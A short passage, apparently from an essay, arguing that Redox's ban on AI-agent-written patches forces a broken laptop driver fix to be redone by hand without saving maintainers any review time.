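The driver is still broken, so the owner can report the fault in an issue, as long as a person writes the text. Another volunteer may then fix it by hand, but will need the owner to test the fix unless they have the same laptop. The owner could also write a new fix, using what the agent found about the cause. Either way, a maintainer has to review the handwritten version, which takes about as long as reviewing the agent's would have. The ban therefore saves the maintainer time on a fix that Redox wants only if nobody writes it by hand.
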